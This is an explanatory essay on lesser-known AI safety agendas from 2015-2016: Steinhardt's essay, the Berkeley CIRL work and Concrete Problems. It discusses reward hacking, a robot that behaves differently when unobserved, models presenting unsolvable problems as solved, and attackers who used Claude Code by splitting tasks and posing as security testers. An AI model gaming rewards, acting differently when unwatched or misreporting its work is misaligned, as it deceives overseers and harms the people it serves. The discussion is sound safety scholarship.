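# Lesser-known AI safety agendas of 2015 and 2016: Steinhardt's essay, the Berkeley proposal and approval-directed agents

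## The documents and the ideas they rely on

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through design faults or through goals that differ from what people want. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers in this young field began to publish agendas, documents that set out which technical problems they thought others should work on. A few became standard references, but three others from the same years have far fewer readers today: an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student at Stanford; the proposals from which Stuart Russell and colleagues built the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley; and a series of blog posts by Paul Christiano on what he called approval-directed agents.

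### The setting

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the future of AI and the risks it may pose to human civilization (Brundage 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit, issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. The founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk responded by pledging $10 million. By the middle of the year the institute had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. This was a large sum for the field, whose two established institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)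 and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, each had a yearly budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

The AI systems of the time did narrow tasks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed computer vision, video games, autonomous vehicles and the board game Go as recent successes of machine learning. Many AI researchers therefore had little patience for talk of superintelligence (Baum, 2016). One of them, Kate Crawford of Microsoft, called it a distraction from the problems AI was already causing. Even Google's announcement of *Concrete Problems*, Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), described most earlier discussion of AI risk as hypothetical and speculative. Anyone who wrote a safety agenda in 2015 was asking colleagues to prepare for machines that did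 not yet exist, and needed to explain why the work could start with existing systems.

Three agendas from these years became famous. FLI's research priorities, which accompanied the open letter, covered law, economics and the regulation of autonomous weapons as well as computer science. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, dealt with mathematical problems that would remain even if a designer had unlimited computing power. *Concrete Problems* set out five problems that researchers could study through experiments on the learning systems of 2016. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a much-read agenda, credits all three among earlier problem statements, which is a fair sign of their standing. It also credits Christiano, but for work dated 2017.

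### The three documents

Steinhardt posted *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* on his personal blog in 2015. The essay dates from June or later, because it mentions that year's attack on the US Office of Personnel Management, which the government disclosed in June. He wrote for other researchers, so he used technical terms freely, and he hoped they would publish their own views in reply. He argues that machine learning lacks the safeguards of ordinary engineering and that highly capable AI will probably need extra ones. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* lists him as a graduate student and the organisation's science advisor.

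CHAI has no single founding text. Its ideas appear first in a short project summary that Russell wrote for the FLI grant programme in 2015, about systems that learn what people want by observing them. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains the funder's launch grant and lists topics the center might study. Berkeley staff reviewed that page, but the funder wrote it, so the reasons it gives for the center are the funder's own. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the grant in a one-sentence notice dated 29 August 2016. The technical core is older than the center. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had written *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for machine learning researchers, by June 2016, when Amodei and colleagues cited it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a two-player game in which a human and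 a robot share the human's goal but only the human knows what it is. Later writers use "assistance games" for a wider family of such games.

Christiano's posts began to appear in late 2014, when he too was a graduate student. He wrote for the small group of people already thinking about AI safety, and he used the blogging site Medium partly so that readers could comment on single sentences. *Recent AI safety work* lists his first posts, including posts on approval-directed agents, bootstrapping, optimization and goals, and what he called the steering problem. The main post, *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after long consideration. The overseer is the person, possibly with machine help, whose judgement guides the system. The site Arbital republished this post and a follow-up, *Concrete approval-directed agents*. The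 posts were working notes that Christiano revised as his views changed, and in the follow-up he says he has dropped one safeguard from the proposal because he no longer believes it reliably helps.

The authors knew one another's work. Steinhardt thanks Christiano for comments on a draft and cites three of his posts, along with several pieces by Russell. FLI recommended money for all three in its 2015 programme, although Steinhardt's share was for a summer school.

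| Date | Document | Author or publisher | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | Book |
| 2014 | *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* | Soares and Fallenstein | Technical report |
| From late 2014 | *Approval directed agents* and related posts | Christiano | Blog posts |
| January 2015 | Open letter and research priorities | FLI | Letter with attached agenda |
| Mid-2015 | Grants to 37 teams, Russell's and Christiano's among them | FLI | Project summaries |
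| 2015, June or later | *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges* | Steinhardt | Blog essay |
| By June 2016 | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Research paper |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Amodei and colleagues | Research paper |
| August 2016 | Launch grant for CHAI | Open Philanthropy | Grant page |

### Basic concepts, with a household robot

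All of these authors take a few ideas from machine learning for granted. Amodei and colleagues explain theirs with a robot that cleans an office. The examples here use a similar robot in a private home.

Suppose the robot's job is to pick up toys from the living-room floor. Its designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action: 10 points for every toy put away, minus 1 point for every minute spent. In reinforcement learning (RL) the robot then learns by trial and error. It tries different movements, receives the points each one earns, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more. What it ends up with is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations the robot passes through, and a₀, a₁, a₂ its actions, RL searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

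R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where R is the reward function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. Over a few minutes of tidying the discount hardly matters, so the sums below leave it out.

Three toys are on the floor, and a vase stands in the way. The robot earns 30 points for the toys and loses one point per minute. It takes six minutes to go around the vase, for a score of 24, and four minutes to go straight through and break it, for a score of 26. A robot that has learned its task perfectly will therefore break the vase. The designer can add a penalty of 50 points for broken vases, which lowers the score for the direct route to −24, but that penalty doesn't cover the guitar, the laptop or the sleeping baby that are also in the house. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about their office robot, saying that it may not be feasible to identify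 and penalize every possible disruption. They also describe reward hacking, in which a system gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, if the reward depended on how little mess the robot's camera could see, the robot could score well by switching the camera off.

Value learning is an attempt to avoid this kind of error by having a system learn what people want instead of having someone write its goal by hand. One method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward function they seem to be pursuing. The robot watches its owner tidy the room for a week and sees that she always walks around the vase, even though this takes two extra minutes. If she values her time at 1 point per minute and always picks the route with the higher total, the vase must be worth more than 2 points to her.

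The robot cannot tell how much more the vase is worth, because a vase worth 3 points and a vase worth 3,000 points would produce exactly the same week of observations. The difference matters only when a sofa blocks the usual path and the detour takes ten extra minutes. A robot that assumes 3 points will then go through the vase, while one that assumes 3,000 will not. The inference also depends on an assumption about how the owner chooses. She may go around the vase out of habit and not miss it at all if it broke. Such an error in the model's assumptions is called misspecification.

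Other things the owner does are even worse evidence of what she values. She leaves her socks on the floor most evenings, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she likes them there. This is why Steinhardt calls learning values a weakly supervised problem. In fully supervised learning, each training example comes with a correct label, while in weakly supervised learning the evidence is indirect or unreliable. Here, even the owner might give wrong answers if asked what she values. IRL was the only existing framework he could point to, and he thought it "very nascent" fifteen years after Andrew Ng and Russell had published algorithms for it.

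Now the family moves, and the new house has a cat. The robot trained in a home without animals, so it treats the cat as a dirty cushion and tries to wash it. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues, who also use the example of a robot washing a pet, write p₀ for the training distribution and p* for the distribution in use. They want the system to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly. Detection matters because a learning system in unfamiliar surroundings may be highly confident in wrong answers. A robot that detected that the cat was unfamiliar could stop and call its owner.

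The vase and the cat are different kinds of failure. With the vase, the goal was wrong, and more training would only have made the robot quicker at breaking vases. With the cat, the goal may have been fine. Even with a heavy penalty for harming animals in its reward function, the robot would still have reached for the soap, because it had never learned to recognise an animal. More varied training is a sensible remedy for this second kind of failure. Amodei and colleagues sort their five problems by this distinction and add an intermediate case, in which somebody can judge the robot's behaviour correctly but it isn't practical to do so often. For example, the owner knows at a glance that a sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone is not, but she will not inspect the bin every day.

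Value learning makes it harder to separate a wrong goal from a failure of learning, because the robot learns the goal itself and can learn it badly. A robot that inferred "spare the vase" in its old home may have learned nothing about guitars, and would then competently pursue a faulty goal in the new home. Most of the disputes over CIRL and approval are about errors of this mixed type. CIRL keeps the robot uncertain about the goal while it learns. Christiano's proposal departs further from the usual goal-directed design, in which an agent picks actions for their expected effect on some outcome, such as a clear floor. An approval-directed robot would instead pick the action its owner would rate highest if she thought about it for long enough.

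### What counts as influence

Several ideas in these documents resemble ideas in later AI systems. Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that the documents directly influenced those systems.

Citation is the most common sign that one document relies on another's ideas, and it is stronger evidence when the later author says what the idea was. A reference in a long list of related work shows only that somebody knew the document existed. In MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning, Taylor and colleagues (2016) credit Christiano with the argument that if methods for aligning AI systems do not scale with intelligence, a gap will open between what people can do safely with those systems and what they can do efficiently.

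Shared authorship is weaker evidence that one document influenced another. Steinhardt and Christiano both co-wrote *Concrete Problems* (Amodei and colleagues), and Steinhardt also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). This shows that ideas could have carried over from their earlier work, but not that they did, since people change their minds and co-authors bring ideas of their own. The evidence is stronger for *Concrete Problems*, which states outright that informal posts by two of its authors, one of them Christiano, inspired parts of the paper.

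Reusing a formal definition is strong evidence that one paper builds on another. A later paper that reuses the players, information and payoffs of the CIRL game is building on CIRL, even if the result has a different name.

The last kind, use in a trained system, needs the most care. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward function that was itself learned from human ratings or comparisons, which sounds much like approval. Christiano later worked on such systems. He finished his PhD in 2017 and then joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan 2021). This links the posts to RLHF through a person, but to credit them with the method, one would also need to show that its developers took it from them.

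Resemblance alone is weak evidence that one document influenced another, because many people had the same ideas in 2015. That year the Future of Life Institute funded three separate projects on learning human preferences from behaviour, including one at Berkeley and one at Oxford. All three resemble the first item on Steinhardt's list of research directions. But his essay, written in June or later, is very unlikely to have given the teams the idea, because they had to apply well before the institute announced its choices in the middle of the year.

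## Steinhardt's case for ordinary and extra precautions

Steinhardt organises *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* around two questions: whether AI deserves the same engineering care as other technologies, such as bridges, and whether it needs precautions beyond those that engineers consider typical. He argues that AI deserves ordinary care even in the short term, because machine learning does not yet offer a typical level of safety. This argument does not depend on superintelligence being possible. He tentatively concludes that AI also needs extra precautions in the long term.

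He also answers the objection that it is too early to worry. He finds the objection reasonable in the abstract, but thinks that researchers already understand some of the risks and that work on them would often make existing systems more usable. He defines "advanced AI" as technology that performs much more complex and general tasks than the systems of 2015. Such technology now exists. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, mention gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. He defines "highly capable AI" as technology that outperforms humans in all or almost all domains. This does not seem to exist yet, since several models fail when Kelly and colleagues ask them how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

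### Four faults of learned models

Steinhardt would like AI systems to be transparent, modular and robust, and to work under well-understood assumptions. He praises machine learning researchers' open-source software and does not think they are bad engineers. His complaint is about the statistical models that this software produces. A training algorithm sets a model's parameters, rather than a person writing the model line by line, and the result tends to have four faults.

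Many learned models had hundreds of thousands of parameters even in 2015, so it was hard to understand how they made a prediction. Engineers usually took one wrong prediction at a time and looked for the features of the input that had influenced it most. For the household robot that tried to wash the cat, they might find that the texture of the fur had misled it. They would then have to start again with the next mistake. Steinhardt doubts that anyone can keep this up, because it takes a lot of effort even for a narrow system.

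They are also monolithic, with no separate parts that an engineer can fix independently. Splitting the work between several smaller models can make things worse. Suppose one model in the robot recognises objects and another decides where to put them. The recogniser often mistakes cushions for blankets, so the second model has learned to put "blankets" on the sofa. If an engineer corrects the recogniser, real blankets will still go on the sofa, but the cushions, now correctly labelled, will end up somewhere random. Steinhardt calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a phrase from D. Sculley and colleagues (2014).

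The third fault is fragility, meaning that a model's performance can become arbitrarily poor under distribution shift. Steinhardt's example is a classifier that, he writes, had 92% accuracy on one dataset and dropped to 58% on a superficially similar one. He took the figures from *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers* (Daumé and Marcu, 2011; first published in 2006), but he misdescribed them. They are the scores of two different classifiers on the same test, which was to decide whether a marked word or phrase in transcripts of phone conversations referred to a person, a political unit such as a country, an organisation, a location, a weapon or a vehicle. The classifier that scored 57.6% had learned only from 23,000 examples in the news. The one that scored 92.1% had learned from the news examples and 1,000 examples from conversations, using a new method for combining the two.

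The two kinds of text were not very similar either, and Daumé and Marcu call the difference significant. A typical news sentence was about the constitutional division of power between the federal government and the states, while a caller talked about his wife and his birthplace. People on the phone talk mostly about themselves and each other, so a program that answered "person" every time would have scored 77.8%, about 20 points more than the classifier trained only on news. Daumé and Marcu's other experiments involved smaller shifts, and performance fell less.

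| Task | Old material → new material | Learned from old only | Learned from new only | Learned from both, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying mentions | News → phone conversations | 57.6 | 81.2 | 92.1 |
| Finding mentions | News → automatic transcripts of broadcasts | 78.3 | 83.5 | 88.2 |
| Restoring capital letters | *Wall Street Journal* → ABC | 95.5 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Restoring capital letters | *Wall Street Journal* → CNN and NPR | 94.6 | 94.7 | 96.8 |

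All scores are percentages on the new material. For finding mentions, the score combines how many mentions a model found with how many of its finds were real. The shift lowered the score by a tenth of a point in the last row and by more than 23 points in the first. The paper supports Steinhardt's claim that a shift can ruin a model, but it does not show a collapse when the old and new data look alike.

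The best models of 2026 fail much less often on simple tasks, though they still fail unpredictably. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 of them on 544 questions, some with pictures, grouped into families of four close variants. Each family was based on a question that people find easy but that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in four attempts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They solved every family when one success in several tries was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

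Random errors would explain part of such a gap. A model that makes random slips in 3% of its answers will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885), and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them and where extra reasoning time helped far less than it did on text. The test also measures something slightly different from Steinhardt's fragility, because it repeats and varies easy questions without controlling how far they lie from the training data. Since every family began with a known failure, the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Even so, a failure rate of a few percent would be unacceptable in a bridge, and a similar error rate on easy tasks matters in any automated process with many steps.

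Steinhardt's fourth fault is that learned models are poorly understood. He means that engineers cannot predict when a model will work, which is a different problem from not knowing how it works inside. They can expect it to do well on the distribution it was trained on, but they know few practical conditions under which a model trained in one situation will succeed in another. One substitute would be a model that could forecast its own success. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. The researchers cut the list to 87, partly because eight had already been resolved. The model's probabilities were useful for ranking the conjectures but badly wrong as chances of success, so a mathematician could use them to decide which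 problem to give the model first, but not whether an attempt was worth the money.

### Five global risks

Steinhardt sets a higher bar for extra precautions. He writes that a system that harms a few people creates a legal liability, but perhaps not a reason for a major effort. He therefore considers only risks that could materially affect a large part of the world's population. He describes five, and thinks each is unlikely but not implausible, but argues that the total risk could still be large. As an invented example, five independent risks of 3% each would give a 14% chance that at least one happens (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14). If all five depended on the same event, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, the total could be as low as 3%. Steinhardt adds that several near-misses may point to some underlying principle that makes AI risky, although he does not say what it would be.

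In mis-optimization, the risk closest to Bostrom's concerns, a highly capable AI gains a lot of power and harms people while pursuing too narrow a goal. Autonomous weapons could be small, cheap drones that are hard to detect, which would appeal to terrorists as well as governments. They could also malfunction. Unemployment could rise too fast for governments to respond, threatening social stability around the world. Opaque systems already trade on financial markets, where they contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse of US share prices. If governments later hand executive functions to systems that nobody understands, Steinhardt fears a loss of sovereignty.

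His warning about cyber-attacks is the most detailed. Attacks were becoming more common, and more physical devices were going online. A small group using AI might take over large numbers of cars and use them as weapons, quickly gaining a decisive military advantage. Such a group would be hard to detect in advance, and it could start with little computing power and gain more by hijacking other people's machines. The largest botnet had already hijacked 30 million computers. AI would also be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because it does not depend on any particular raw material.

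Ten years later, an attack confirmed part of this. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributing the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The attackers divided the job into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its defences. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

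Steinhardt was right that AI would let a few people do the work of many. But these attackers had a state behind them, and they sought information and did not target cars or other devices. They were also easier to stop than he expected, because they used a model on Anthropic's servers, where the company could notice the activity and close their accounts. It could not have done this with a model that anyone can download and run, which is closer to the situation Steinhardt had in mind. His remark about raw materials also applies better to copying a finished model than to building one, because training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, whose sale governments can restrict.

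### Why AI may be harder to control than a bridge

Most of these risks do not require an AI with bad goals. The bad goals in 2025 came from the spies, and mass unemployment could result from systems that do exactly what their owners want. So Steinhardt needs a separate argument that AI itself would be hard to control, and he gives four reasons.

One reason Steinhardt gives for extra precautions is that an AI may be "agent-like". It can choose among many more possible behaviours than a bridge has, and people's intuitions about how it will pursue a goal may be wrong. In the household robot example, the designer did not expect the robot to go through the vase.

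Another is speed. An AI that learns from experience and runs faster than a human brain may change too quickly for the usual process of trial and error. So far, developers have still relied on that process: they release a model, find out how people misuse it or where it fails, and correct the next version. Anthropic's response to the espionage campaign followed this pattern. Developers can continue this way only while each mistake is small enough to recover from and new abilities do not arrive faster than the corrections.

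Steinhardt also points out that AI works in open-ended domains. A bridge mainly has to stay up, so its builders can rely on a few well-studied properties such as tensile strength. Nobody has a comparable list for a system that writes programs, gives medical advice and runs a household. *Humanity's First Exam* covers 20 categories of elementary skill, but even a perfect score would not show whether a model would help a spy who claimed to be a security tester.

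The last reason is that AI acquires knowledge easily but has difficulty acquiring values. Steinhardt calls this asymmetry fundamental, and his argument about mis-optimization depends on it.

### Knowledge and values

When Steinhardt wrote, almost every system learned about the world from data but pursued a goal that people had written by hand. The spread of RLHF has changed that, but his deeper argument does not depend on the techniques of 2015. An AI with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and can detect them, but one with the wrong values may never get any sign that it is mistaken. Capabilities should therefore be easier to improve than values, and a system could become powerful while its goals remained poor.

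The household robot shows the difference. If it believes that the kitchen door opens inwards, it will push, and the door will not move. One attempt corrects the belief. Now suppose that it treats the vase as worth 3 points when the owner would say 3,000. It predicts that the vase will break if it drives straight ahead, and the vase breaks. The prediction was correct, and nothing about the pieces on the floor suggests that 3 was the wrong number. In terms of probability, let V be a hypothesis about what the vase is worth to the owner and O an observation. If O is equally likely whether or not V is true, then Bayes' rule gives

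P(V | O) = P(V)

and the observation has taught the robot nothing about the owner's values, however much it taught it about vases.

However, the robot also observes its owner. Suppose it considers 3 points and 3,000 points equally likely, and expects a 20% chance that she will shout in the first case and a 90% chance in the second. If she shouts, the probability of 3,000 points rises from 50% to about 82% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2)). Human reactions are part of reality, so reality provides evidence about human values. Steinhardt allows for this when he says that values are only "weakly informed" by reality, so the disagreement is about how weak the evidence is.

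Language models have a great deal of knowledge about human values. Their training text is full of quarrels, apologies, court rulings and advice to friends, and training corrects a model that predicts such text badly, just as it corrects one that predicts a physics textbook badly. By learning to predict what people write, the model also learns what they object to and why. A current language model needs no special training to work out that an owner would rather wait two minutes than lose a vase. An early form of this reply appears in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), a blog post in which Kaj Sotala interprets an argument by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. On Sotala's reading, human happiness is a complicated concept that depends on context, but so are concepts in general. Getting an AI to understand human values would then be one part of getting AI right, and a system too crude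 to manage it would probably be too crude to be very powerful.

This is a strong reply to the claim that AI will remain ignorant of human values, but a much weaker one to the fear of mis-optimization, because a system can know what people value without acting on it. Suppose two robots both know how much their owner loves her vase. The first robot's reward function subtracts 50 points for a broken vase, and the second's subtracts 50 points for a scolding. As before, the detour earns 24 points and the direct route 26 before any penalty. During training the owner is always at home and scolds the robot whenever it breaks something, so the direct route is worth −24 to both robots and both take the detour. When she goes to work, the direct route is still worth −24 to the first robot but is now worth 26 to the second, which drives through the vase. The second robot's beliefs were accurate throughout,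 so better knowledge would not have helped. The owner could not have told the two robots apart by watching them during training.

Something similar happens in real systems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes models that recognise that a problem has no valid solution and then present it as solved. Lack of engineering skill does not seem to be the main explanation, since 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52 standard problems, yet the models still differed in how well they rejected problems with a false premise. A likely cause is training that rewards finished answers, although a model may also lose track of what it noticed earlier. Either way, the models had the relevant knowledge, but it did not determine their answers. In a later talk, *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) focused on what he called intent alignment,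 getting a system to conform to its designer's intended goals. On that description, the difficulty lies in what the system does, whatever it may know.

One weakness of the rejoinder is that it treats knowledge and goals as separate parts. That is true of the two robots but less clearly true of a language model, because no line in its program states its goal and the same training shapes what it knows and how it behaves. A model that understands a request better will often carry it out better, and companies have good reason to train for that because customers complain about assistants that ignore what they want. So people can supply the signal that Steinhardt says the world does not, as long as they can see what the system does and judge it correctly. Knowledge also doesn't correct itself automatically, even when feedback is clear. A proof is either valid or not, yet ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra still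 misjudged its chances of solving conjectures.

Steinhardt's asymmetry therefore holds in a narrower form. AI systems can learn what people value in much the same way as they learn other facts, but only human checks and corrections push them to act on it, and people can correct only what they are able to judge. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its ultimate goals. Steinhardt rejects the strongest form of this thesis, but he does not need it, because mis-optimization is possible if good values do not reliably come with intelligence. The danger is greatest where a system acts unobserved or does work too complicated for anyone to assess, which helps explain why his five research directions include transparency as well as value learning.

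## From Steinhardt's research list to Concrete Problems

Steinhardt ends *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* with five research directions in which he thinks people could make important progress right away. A year later, he and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with four others, and it also lists five research problems. The two lists share no headings, but much of Steinhardt's list reappears in the later one under other names.

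### The five directions

Value learning comes first, and Steinhardt would like researchers to develop more frameworks for it besides IRL.

The next topic on Steinhardt's list is weakly supervised learning. People's answers and actions are both unreliable evidence of their values, which also change over time, and hand-labelled examples would probably contain systematic errors. He therefore asks for theoretical guarantees that a learner can recover a quantity it observes only indirectly, as long as certain well-understood assumptions hold.

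A small example shows what such a guarantee looks like. A mother, father and son tell the household robot which objects on the floor are rubbish. They often disagree, and the robot never finds out who is right. Suppose each of them does better than guessing, is equally reliable on every object, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Let m be twice the mother's accuracy minus 1, so that m is 0 if she guesses and 1 if she is always right, and define f and s in the same way for the father and son. If the mother and father agree on a share a of the objects, then

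2a − 1 = m × f

and the same holds for the other two pairs. The robot can count agreements. Say the parents agree on 74% of objects, mother and son on 66%, and father and son on 62%. Then mf = 0.48, ms = 0.32 and fs = 0.24, so

m² = (mf × ms) ÷ fs = 0.64

which makes m 0.8 and the mother's accuracy 90%. The father's comes out at 80% and the son's at 70%. The robot has measured everyone's reliability without seeing a single correct answer.

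All of this depends on the mistakes being independent. If the whole family is wrong about the same 20% of objects and right about the rest, they will always agree, and the robot will conclude that nobody makes mistakes. Steinhardt worries about shared, systematic errors like these. They seem likely with values, since people pick up many of their moral views from one another.

Steinhardt's direction on formal specification and verification starts from the idea of stating precisely what an AI should do and then proving that it does so. The proof is hard for large systems, but stating the goal may be harder. For example, he finds it unclear what formal language could express the claim that a program transcribes speech almost perfectly. He had made a similar point to Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, on 21 January 2014. According to MIRI's summary (2014), he said specialists were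 already fairly good at proving that a program meets formal requirements, but few worked on finding requirements that match what people intuitively want, because they saw no good approach.

On transparency, Steinhardt argues that if people can follow how an AI makes decisions, it should be relatively easy to ensure that its impact is positive. He expects the most trouble with systems that reach a decision through a long series of computations, each building on the last.

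The remaining direction, strategic assessment and planning, falls mostly outside computer science. It includes studying how attackers might use machine learning, forecasting unemployment, working out policies in response, and looking for risks nobody has noticed yet. Steinhardt thinks AI researchers should do some of this themselves and share the rest with economists, policy experts and security experts.

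He adds that the research would "in many cases" also bring short-term benefits, and he says so outright about value learning. The claim is also plausible for transparency, since engineers can fix a mistake sooner if they can see why the system made it, and for weak supervision, since correct labels cost money. It is least convincing for strategic assessment, because a better unemployment forecast does not improve any existing AI system. Steinhardt cared about short-term benefits partly because they could interest other researchers. In the 2014 conversation he advised MIRI to talk about bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems, because people could then work on safety without first accepting MIRI's views on self-improving AI.

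### Two objections from readers

When Steinhardt shared the essay on an online forum in 2015, one reader argued that value learning sets an almost impossible standard. If a powerful AI maximizes a learned reward function, that function must be free of errors even far from the training data, because the AI might eventually find any error. The learner would also have to correct mistakes in the data. Ordinary machine learning aims for a low average error, which is much less demanding.

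Suppose the household robot has learned the right score for all but one of a million possible plans. The remaining plan floods the house and should score −100, but the robot gives it 900. The average error is only a thousandth of a point. A robot that compares just 100 plans, drawn at random, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the flooding plan. One that compares half a million has an even chance, and one that compares them all will flood the house, because tidying the living room earns only 24.

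"No error anywhere" is still too strict. If the robot scored the flood at −90, it would be wrong by ten points but would never choose it. An error does this kind of damage only when it lifts a bad plan above the best good one. But the reader was right that a more thorough search makes a rare error more dangerous, and Amodei and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2016. They suggest several reward functions as one defence, with the robot going by the lowest score, for example. A second function would stop the robot from choosing the flood if it scored the flood at −100, but not if it had the same error as the first.

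Another reader doubted that accurate vision systems could be transparent. The obvious transparent design would explicitly model the objects that might be in a picture, their poses, the lighting, the background, the camera and the physics connecting them. Researchers had tried approximations of this, but neural networks had performed much better by learning shortcuts, such as recognising an animal by the texture of its coat. Such a network may mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. The reader suspected that any system of similar accuracy would have to be a huge collection of such shortcuts, which no one could understand.

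It now looks possible to understand parts of such a collection after training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features that represent Texas and others that favour the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This was a language model, but nobody had designed it to be readable either. Its answer took two steps in a row, which is a short case of the serial computation that worried Steinhardt. However, the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The results show that accurate models are not completely opaque, but they explain far too little to certify a model as safe.

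### What Concrete Problems kept and left out

"Concrete Problems" covers only accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. This excludes most of Steinhardt's global risks, such as terrorism with drones and mass unemployment. Amodei and colleagues also saw no need for extreme scenarios about superintelligence, even though Olah called all five of their problems "minor issues today" when he announced the paper.

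Their treatment of side effects shows the approach. A designer cannot list everything that a robot might break, so they suggest penalizing change itself. In the living room from the earlier example, the robot scores 24 if it goes around the vase and 26 if it breaks it. Now take away k points for every object that ends up different from how it would have been if the robot had stood still. Tidying changes three toys, and the direct route changes the vase as well:

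- around the vase: 24 − 3k
- through the vase: 26 − 4k
- staying in the charger: 0

The robot spares the vase if k is more than 2, and still tidies if k is less than 8. Above 8, it stays in its charger. Between 2 and 8, it also spares the guitar, even though nobody told it to.

The paper points out several difficulties with this idea. If the designer compares the room with its original state, the robot also loses points for changes that other people make, and has a reason to stop its owner from moving the furniture. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing avoids that, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as never changing or as changing all the time.

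"Concrete Problems" looks for general causes of reward hacking, so that designers don't have to treat each case as a separate blunder. One cause is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A cleaning robot's success may normally correlate with how much bleach it uses, but if the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. Another cause is that a reward must be computed somewhere physical, such as in a sensor, and a capable system could tamper with it. One possible precaution is a trip wire, a weakness that designers deliberately leave in and monitor so that they can stop the system if it exploits it.

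Scalable oversight concerns tasks that people can judge well but not often. Concrete Problems proposes training a system that sees its reward in only 10% of episodes and checking whether it learns nearly as fast as one that always sees it. Safe exploration concerns the dangers of learning by trial and error. A robot should experiment with ways of mopping, for example, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Programmers can give a robot helicopter a fixed rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such rules cover only the dangers they have thought of. More general options include practising in simulation and exploring only where the system can recover from its worst mistake. For distribution shift, the paper proposes testing whether a speech recogniser trained on a standard dataset can accurately estimate its uncertainty on noisy or accented speech.

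| Topic | Steinhardt's essay (2015) | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Research direction | IRL and CIRL appear among possible remedies for several problems | Carried over as a tool |
| Weakly supervised learning | Research direction | Methods under scalable oversight and distribution shift | Carried over, split in two |
| Formal specification and verification | Research direction | A partial defence against reward hacking; "often not feasible" for modern machine learning | Carried over in part |
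| Transparency | Research direction | One speculative idea under side effects; otherwise a related problem | Mostly dropped |
| Strategic assessment | Research direction | Policy appears as a related problem | Dropped |
| Global risks | Five types | Mis-optimization survives as the wrong objective, without the global scale | Mostly dropped |
| Distribution shift | A fault of learned models | Main problem | Carried over and expanded |
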